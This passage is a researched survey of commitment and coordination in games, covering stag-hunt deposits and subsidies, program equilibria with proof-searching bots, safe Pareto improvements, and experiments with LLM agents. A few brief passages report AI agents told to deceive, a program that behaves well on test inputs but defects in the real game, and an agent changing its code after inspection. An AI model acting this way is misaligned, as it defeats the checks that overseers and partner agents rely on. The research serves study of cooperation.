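Huck and Müller had 120 students play five rounds, with new partners each time. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose S.

| Chance of a wrong report | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

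Leaders learned to use their advantage when there was noise, which supports van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller attribute the lack of progress without noise to boredom. The experiment doesn't test coordination games, where the concern is that players might keep choosing hare, the safe option.

The effort of checking a commitment can do as much harm as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's choice reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the choice were hidden. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to check. Commitment regains its value in models where players are less than fully rational. For software agents, this favors delivering proof of a commitment automatically, so that no agent has to decide whether to check.

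The proof also has to cover an agent's ability to keep its promise, as well as its intention to do so. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes LLM agents promising things that their deployment gives them no means to do. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions can't keep a promise to follow up next week, however sincere it seems. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists further weak points: legal contracts leave gaps and cost money to enforce, mediators may have interests of their own, and an agent may modify its code after inspection.

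### How large a deposit has to be

Ann can keep the option of hunting hare but make it more expensive by leaving a deposit *D* with a third party, which she forfeits if she hunts hare. Hunting hare then pays her 3 − *D*, so she should hunt stag if she thinks the probability that Ben will hunt stag is at least (3 − *D*)/4.

| Deposit | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
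| 3 | 0% |

Any deposit above 3 makes hunting stag dominant for Ann, because it then pays her more than hunting hare even if she hunts stag alone. Only one hunter has to post such a deposit, because if Ben can verify Ann's, he expects her to hunt stag and does the same. She gets the money back, so she loses only the use of it in the meantime.

A smaller deposit makes stag less risky without ruling out hare. If both hunters deposit 2 and the payoffs are common knowledge, both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. Each then gets 1, and a hunter who switched to stag alone would get 0.

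### Smaller payments when the payoffs are uncertain

Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, shows that smaller payments are enough in a global game. Add an uncertain amount *x* to the payoff for hunting stag, and let each hunter see *x* with a slight private error. A planner who doesn't know *x* publicly offers a subsidy *s* to anyone who hunts stag. (Taxing hare by the same amount would have the same effect on incentives.) To make everyone hunt stag whenever *x* is above some value $\tilde{x}$, and to make this the only equilibrium, the planner should offer

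$$s = c - \tilde{x} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w(n),$$

where *c* is the payoff for hare, *N* is the number of hunters and *w*(*n*) is what a stag hunter gains when *n* others join in. The last term is an average because a hunter at the threshold considers every number of others joining equally likely, as in the Laplacian belief.

In the running example, *c* is 3, *w*(0) is 0 and *w*(1) is 4. If the planner sets $\tilde{x}$ to 0, the subsidy is 3 − 0 − 2 = 1, a third of the payment needed to make stag dominant. At this payment, stag and hare also do equally well in the fifty-fifty test of risk dominance. Learners that settle on the risk-dominant action should therefore switch to stag once the payment exceeds 1, even if the payoffs are certain.

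A small subsidy has a large effect because it also works indirectly. Ann's subsidy makes her more willing to hunt stag, which makes stag more attractive to Ben, which makes it more attractive to Ann, and so on. These indirect effects require the subsidies to be common knowledge. The scheme, which is designed to remove uncertainty about behavior, also relies on the other payoffs not being common knowledge.

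The saving shrinks when success requires more people. If ten hunters must all take part, the average gain is only 0.4, so each needs a subsidy of 2.6. For known payoffs, economists have derived "divide and conquer" schemes that rank the players and pay each one enough to take part even if only those ranked earlier do. Such a scheme would pay nine hunters 3 each and the last nothing, for a total of 27. Heijmans's scheme costs 26 and treats all ten alike.

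Too large a subsidy can also cause a failure. With two hunters, a subsidy of 3 moves the threshold for hunting stag down to *x* = −2. When *x* is between −2 and −1, the hunters go for the stag even though, without the subsidy, a shared stag is worth less than a hare. The largest subsidy that avoids this is 2. Heijmans mentions a parallel in nuclear power, where light-water reactors came to dominate after the US Navy favored them early on, although later evidence suggests that two competing designs were better.

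### What a commitment reveals

Heijmans's planner sets the subsidy without knowing *x*. If the planner knew *x*, the hunters could learn something about it from the size of the subsidy. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) shows that such signaling can bring back multiple equilibria.

This model resembles the earlier one of coups, but adds a policymaker who defends the regime. An attacker pays a cost *r* and gets 1 if the regime falls. If *r* is fixed, there is one equilibrium, and the regime falls when its strength θ is below 1 − *r*, so a higher *r* lets weaker regimes survive. If the policymaker instead sees θ and then pays to raise *r*, the increase is also evidence about θ, because a very weak policymaker wouldn't find it worth the expense and a very strong one wouldn't need it.

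*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) analyzes a version in which raising *r* above its minimum costs half the square of the increase. The table uses Lukyanov's formulas with a minimum *r* of 0.5 and private errors of at most 0.1.

| What agents treat as a reason not to attack | Policymakers who raise *r* | Regime falls if θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the policymaker does | None | 0.5 |
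| An *r* of at least 0.7 | θ from 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.02 |
| An *r* of at least 0.9 | θ from 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.08 |

Each row is an equilibrium. If agents ignore the policy, raising *r* is a waste of money. If they back down at 0.7, a policymaker of intermediate strength raises *r* to exactly 0.7, which confirms that the regime is strong enough to survive. A policymaker who expects agents to back down only at 0.9 has to spend more to confirm the same thing. Lukyanov finds that when private signals are precise, as they are here, equilibria that require a larger intervention never benefit the policymaker. When signals are noisy enough, these equilibria can benefit a strong policymaker by discouraging attacks even when it doesn't intervene.

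Angeletos and colleagues find several equilibria even when each agent observes the policy with private noise, so making the policy harder to observe doesn't remove the multiplicity. The multiplicity does depend on having several agents, because when the policymaker faces a single large agent, the outcome becomes unique as the noise vanishes. A platform that wants a subsidy to lead many agents to a single outcome would therefore do better to fix the subsidy rule before it learns anything about the payoffs.

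### LLM agents with enforceable commitments

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of LLM agents divide up work in the video game Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them has to build it. A should hand over planks if B is the builder, and the finished table if A is.

The agents make commitments that software can execute. Each proposal lists, in short code, the steps the sender will take and the steps it asks its partner to take. If the two agents' plans fit together, they become a commitment. For example, agent A might then owe agent B planks, and B would owe the remaining work only once a check of B's inventory confirms that the planks have arrived. This resembles the game in which Ben sees Ann's irreversible move before he chooses.

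Agents using a model with 0.8 billion parameters completed all 128 sets of test tasks whether they communicated in the short code or ordinary language, but the short code cut the median time to reach a commitment from 7.1 to 2.3 seconds. On types of task absent from training, agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time.

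The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would keep commitments they were tempted to break, because the agents shared a goal and their messages always arrived. It does show that agents can keep commitments to the wrong actions. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the partner's feedback with feedback that assigned the work wrongly, agents based on a DeepSeek model kept all 403 commitments they made but completed none of the 480 original tasks.

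In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues gave agents selfish goals. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, and each starts with chips for only one color. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but either can break that promise. In another version, they first negotiate a contract, which a program then enforces. An agent that can't make a payment it owes under the contract scores 0. Contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

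The bank runs simulated by Fu and colleagues are closer to the stag hunt. In further versions, agents could make commitments that the simulation enforced, in three forms:

- The bank pays depositors to lock in their money, provided that it survives.
- The bank asks for unpaid commitments, which depositors can leave with one round's notice.
- Depositors form their own coalition, see how much its members have committed, and give notice before leaving.

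Coalitions cut the failure rate from 77% to 26%. Payment came with the strictest commitment but was not the most effective method. Across all three financial settings, early participation scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the central player (the bank, borrower or project founder) paid for commitments, compared with 0.57 for unpaid agreements and 0.60 for coalitions. Successful groups built broad commitment early, before defensive behavior could become self-reinforcing. Payments also weaken the bank they are meant to save, because they add to what it owes.

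These results can't isolate the effect of commitments on what agents expect each other to do. Locked-in money can't leave the bank, so each commitment makes the bank safer even if nobody else reacts to it. Coalition members also learn things that depositors in the basic version don't. A version in which agents could see the same information but couldn't bind themselves would help separate these effects.

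## Commitments conditional on reading the other agent's program

Ann may not want to commit to stag outright. She could instead promise to hunt stag if Ben does. But if Ben makes the same promise, they can keep their promises either by both hunting stag or by both hunting hare. Other pairs of conditional promises can't be kept at all. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, but the two prices can't each be $50 below the other.

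Players can avoid this trouble by making their choices depend on the text of each other's commitments rather than on the resulting actions. In a model that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's source code and outputs an action. Every program must eventually stop, so each pair of programs has a definite outcome. A program equilibrium is a pair in which neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

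### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below come from Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Unlike the stag hunt, this game has no selection problem. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

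Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". The two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 0, so she has no reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

The comparison is literal, however, so if Ben's developer adds a space, renames a variable or writes the same rule in another language, both programs defect. Two independent developers would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and a huge number of texts would work equally well. They would face the same problem as players who have to choose the same lever from many identical ones.

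### Programs that look for proofs

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that base their choice on what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

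Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This result is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and both copies would defect.

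Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, explains why the copies cooperate. It states that if a proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C. Let C be "both copies cooperate". The system can prove from the code alone that C is true if it has a proof, because the copies search for a proof of C and cooperate if they find one. By the theorem, C has a proof, and the copies find it and cooperate.

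The argument behind the theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Applied to DUPOC, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both copies cooperate." Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Putting these together gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
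3. The copies look for such a proof and cooperate if they find it. So if S has a proof, both copies cooperate.
4. Step 3 is exactly what S says, so the reasoning up to this point proves S. Since S has a proof, both copies cooperate.

Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It guarantees that the required proofs fit within *k* characters when *k* is large enough.

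CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It sounds friendlier than DUPOC, but two copies of it defect, because the same argument now proves defection. In the stag hunt, expecting stag at every level of the regress was as consistent as expecting hare, but two copies of either of these programs reach whichever outcome they try to prove.

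DUPOC also cooperates with some programs that aren't copies of it, such as one that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, while CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects.

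Searching all proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the search would take a fraction of a second if the programs tried the right proof first. But the details of that proof depend on how developers write the programs, so gaining this speed leaves them less freedom to write the programs differently. Some outcomes also depend on another program's search failing to find a proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search failed can take a longer proof than any the search covers.

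### More equilibria, not fewer

Letting players read each other's programs adds a cooperative equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If Ben submits "always defect", Ann can do no better than to defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes remains an equilibrium when players can read each other's programs. In the stag hunt, therefore, both players submitting "always hunt stag" is a program equilibrium, and so is both submitting "always hunt hare".

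Kalai and colleagues show that conditional commitments can sustain many other equilibria. Two players can achieve in equilibrium any average payoffs they could reach by coordinating their actions, with a joint lottery if necessary, as long as each player gets at least what it can secure against a hostile opponent. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. This one holds even though each player is free not to commit.

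In the stag hunt, each hunter can secure 3 by hunting hare. The equilibrium payoffs therefore include every equal pair from 3 each to 4 each, and lopsided pairs such as 3 for Ann and 3.75 for Ben. To get the lopsided pair, the programs use a lottery in which both hunt stag three times in four and Ann hunts stag alone the rest of the time. If Ann submits any other program, Ben's program hunts hare and she gets at most 3. A game with two equilibria (or three, counting the one in which both randomize) now has infinitely many, and the players have to coordinate on programs instead of actions.

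The stag hunt is a favorable case. Suppose Ann submits a version of DUPOC that hunts stag if it can prove that Ben's program will, and otherwise hunts hare. She gets either 4 or 3, never 0. Always hunting hare would give her exactly 3, so she loses nothing by submitting the conditional program, whatever she expects from Ben. If he reasons the same way, they both hunt stag. She no longer needs to be 75% confident that he will hunt stag, because her program hunts hare unless it can prove that his will hunt stag.

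In a population where a share *x* of hunters use the conditional program and the rest always hunt hare, the conditional hunters earn 3 + *x* on average, while the others earn 3. The conditional program can therefore spread from a tiny share, whereas unconditional stag hunting spreads only once more than three quarters of the population do it.

Hare remains an equilibrium here, but neither player has a good reason to choose the program that leads to it. This requires hare to give the same payoff whatever Ben does, which is not true in Aumann's version of the game. Each program must also be clear enough for the other's proof search, or both players will hunt hare.

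Conditional commitments help less when agents prefer different equilibria. In the format game (2 for an agent's favorite format, 1 for the other's, 0 for a mismatch), the buyer's and supplier's agents might each submit a program that accepts the other's format only if it can prove that the other program will never accept its own. The folk theorem allows any split between their favorite outcomes, so it doesn't determine which one they should agree on.

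### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They look instead for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave everyone better off whichever equilibrium the players would have reached. (An ordinary Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.) Someone who chooses the game that others will play, such as a market designer, can also use the idea.

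This takes some care, because even an obvious proposal can leave one agent worse off than it expected to be without it. Suppose the two agents in the format game agree to toss a coin whenever they choose different formats. A mismatch then gives each of them 1.5 on average instead of 0, but the agreement also changes how they will play. An agent that insists on its own format now gets 2 if the other gives way and 1.5 if it doesn't. An agent that gives way gets 1.5 or 1 in the same two cases. Both will therefore insist and get 1.5 on average. If the buyer's agent had expected the supplier's agent to give way, it was counting on 2, so it now has a reason to reject the coin toss.

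A safe improvement avoids this by leaving the strategic structure of the game alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how people play:

- Removing an action that is always worse than some other action doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the labels of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies these assumptions to a version of Chicken in which the column player has an extra option, conceding.

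| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The column player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede voluntarily. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8, which the players can share if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. They agree to play a new game in which each chooses one of two tokens. The tokens have meaning only because the agreement specifies what the players must do after each combination.

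| | Token dare | Token swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Token dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If both choose "token swerve", for example, the column player concedes and receives 4 of the row player's 8. If both choose "token dare", they draw lots so that both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Each payoff in the token game lies halfway between the original payoff and 5, so the game is still Chicken on a different scale, and the players should play it as they would have played the original. Neither ends up worse off, however they would have played the original, and they don't have to agree on how they would have played it.

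The method doesn't select an equilibrium. Two stubborn players still collide, although they each lose 2 instead of 9. They may also have several safe improvements to choose from. In this example, another safe improvement would add 2 to every payoff of the row player and leave the column player's payoffs unchanged. The players disagree about which improvement is better, so some of the bargaining is now over which one to use.

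*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds such improvements into the programs. Each program has a default way of playing and a rule for renegotiating. If the defaults would produce an inefficient outcome, the renegotiation rules replace it with a better one, provided both players submitted programs with compatible rules.

Some games have no safe improvement using tokens. In the format game, the outcomes that pay 2 and 1 or 1 and 2 can't be made better for one agent without being made worse for the other. Any change of scale must therefore leave payoffs of 1 and 2 unchanged, which also leaves 0 unchanged, so mismatches still pay 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the players sell an outsider a financial contract whose value depends on the outcome of the token game. This makes an improvement possible in nearly every game in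 which the total payoff can vary. Players don't need tokens in the stag hunt if they can bind themselves jointly, because they can commit to stag.

For LLM agents, the weakest point is the assumption that a game's labels don't matter. Agents that respond to wording, as the investors in the mutual fund experiment did, may play the token game differently from how they would have played the original, and then the improvement would not be safe.

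### Partial transparency

So far, each program has read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when it has less information. Each program receives a belief, a list of the programs the other player might have submitted and the probability of each. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, a threshold the paper calls the program's caution.

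Partial information about the other player's program can be useless. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but does something different, the equilibria without randomizing have the same outcomes as in the original game. For example, suppose Ben sees only how Ann's program behaves on some test inputs. If her program can tell the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in the tests and defect in the real game. Ben's program then can't make its choice depend on hers, so mutual defection is again the only outcome.

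To see how much information is enough, Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DUPOC, CUPOD, "always cooperate" and "always defect". When each program knows exactly which one it faces, the equilibria fall into three groups:

| Equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 61% | 1.5 |
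| Mutual defection | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DUPOC at least one time in nine. No other program appears in all of them.

Full transparency therefore doesn't select an outcome. Duclaux and colleagues next simulated replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. Every population they tried with eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those with ten.

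They then varied transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about which program it faces, to 1, where it learns exactly which one. They found a sharp threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

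More cautious programs need more information. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about how similar the source code looks. Programs that require certainty cooperate fully only when transparency is complete.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because "always defect" is the best reply to itself. Transparency creates the cooperative equilibrium, and the replicator dynamics select it. As in the earlier models in which learning picks the outcome, the result depends on where the population starts. Duclaux and colleagues drew their starting populations at random from all eight programs, so most began with a fair number of conditional cooperators. They also studied only the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single equilibrium without transparency.

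### LLM agents that exchange code

LLM agents can write and read programs, though they can't prove theorems about each other's neural networks. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

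This accuracy is well short of proof, though the stag hunt needs only 75% confidence. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because overall accuracy doesn't measure how often a verdict of "cooperative" is correct. The test also used ordinary code, none of it written to deceive the reader.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents based on Kimi K2, an open model, wrote programs to play ten rounds against each other. They then saw each other's code and rewrote their own, ten times in all. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first of the ten stages and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The agents still reacted to each other's code,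 but between games, when they rewrote their programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three kinds of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative agents or the deceptive ones, so open code did not produce a single outcome. The result is hard to compare with Duclaux and colleagues' result because a repeated game can sustain cooperation even if nobody reads code, and the experiment had no version with the code hidden.

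Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, tested two agents based on o4-mini on three coordination games. The agents took turns reading each other's programs and rewriting their own, with feedback on their payoffs. In one of the games, the Climbing Game, both players always get the same payoff, and mistakes carry a severe penalty.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
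|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Play 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Play 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If the opponent chose each action with equal probability, the row player would average −6.3 from action 1 and 3.7 from action 3. The agents nevertheless reached the payoff of 11 immediately, and they reached the best outcome in the other two games within one round of rewriting. Their results were unstable in a harder task, collecting food on a grid.

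These agents did much better than the independently written programs in the light-bulb game, but the procedure made coordination easier. The agents moved in turn, so each could respond to a fixed program, and their interests were identical. The procedure also kept the pair of programs with the highest total payoff, which builds in payoff dominance. The finished programs didn't read each other when they ran. The experiment is therefore closer to the models in which players take turns than to Tennenholtz's, where each player submits a program without knowing what the other will submit.

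### Strategies written in prose

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) has players submit their strategies in ordinary language instead of code. In each round, an LLM reads both players' strategies and applies one of them to decide whether that player splits an endowment equally with the other or takes it all. Every player plays both roles against every other player. Each additional unit of money is worth less than the last, so with an endowment of 60, a player gains about five times as much value when the other shares as they lose by sharing.

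Claude Opus 4.6 judged a tournament between nine strategies. The winner, Mirror, shares with a player if and only if that player would share with it. Conditional strategies like Mirror did better than always sharing or always taking. Always taking loses heavily because almost every player that reads such a strategy takes from it in return.

Mirror has the same problem as the promises at the start of this section. When it meets a copy of itself, its text is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Claude, as the judge, chose sharing based on how it read the text, without using Löb's theorem. Since one model judged every round of the tournament, the players in effect shared a convention for resolving circular strategies. Two agents that used different models to read each other's strategies might not resolve them in the same way.

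Glass also found that two strategies meant to support cooperation conflict with each other. One takes from players who share with everybody, because sharing with everybody rewards selfishness. The other takes from anyone who would take from those generous players. Each strategy punishes what the other requires, so they take from each other. Reading each other's rules does not help these players, because the rules are incompatible.

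### Agents that know how similar they are

An agent may know little about another agent's program except that it resembles its own. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When it was, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

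The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less at higher scores and not at all by the top of the scale. (Each figure comes from only ten samples.)

Most of the models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. They often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated that cooperating would give them a higher payoff. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory allows an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, but causal decision theory doesn't, because the choice has no effect on the other agent. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even when the score was 100%.

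Kundu and colleagues turn the first kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept. Let the players' similarity, *b*, be the probability that if one player switched actions, the other would too. Suppose both hunters in the stag hunt plan to hunt hare. A hunter who switches to stag expects a payoff of 4*b*, compared with 3 for staying with hare, so both hunting hare is an equilibrium only if *b* is at most 3/4. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium for every *b*. When *b* is above 3/4, it is the only symmetric equilibrium, even though the payoffs are still common knowledge. High enough similarity therefore solves the selection problem in this game for players who accept evidential reasoning.

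It helps only when matching actions is enough, and matching was not enough in the light-bulb game. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, cooperation was also much harder with more than two players.

The agents would also need a trustworthy similarity score. Kundu and colleagues computed similarity from the models' answers on existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as moral dilemmas and science, and the choice of benchmark barely affected cooperation. The Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. When models instead judged similarity by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated each other as very similar and cooperated more reliably. An agent that believes such a score too readily will cooperate with partners that don't resemble it, and those partners can exploit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
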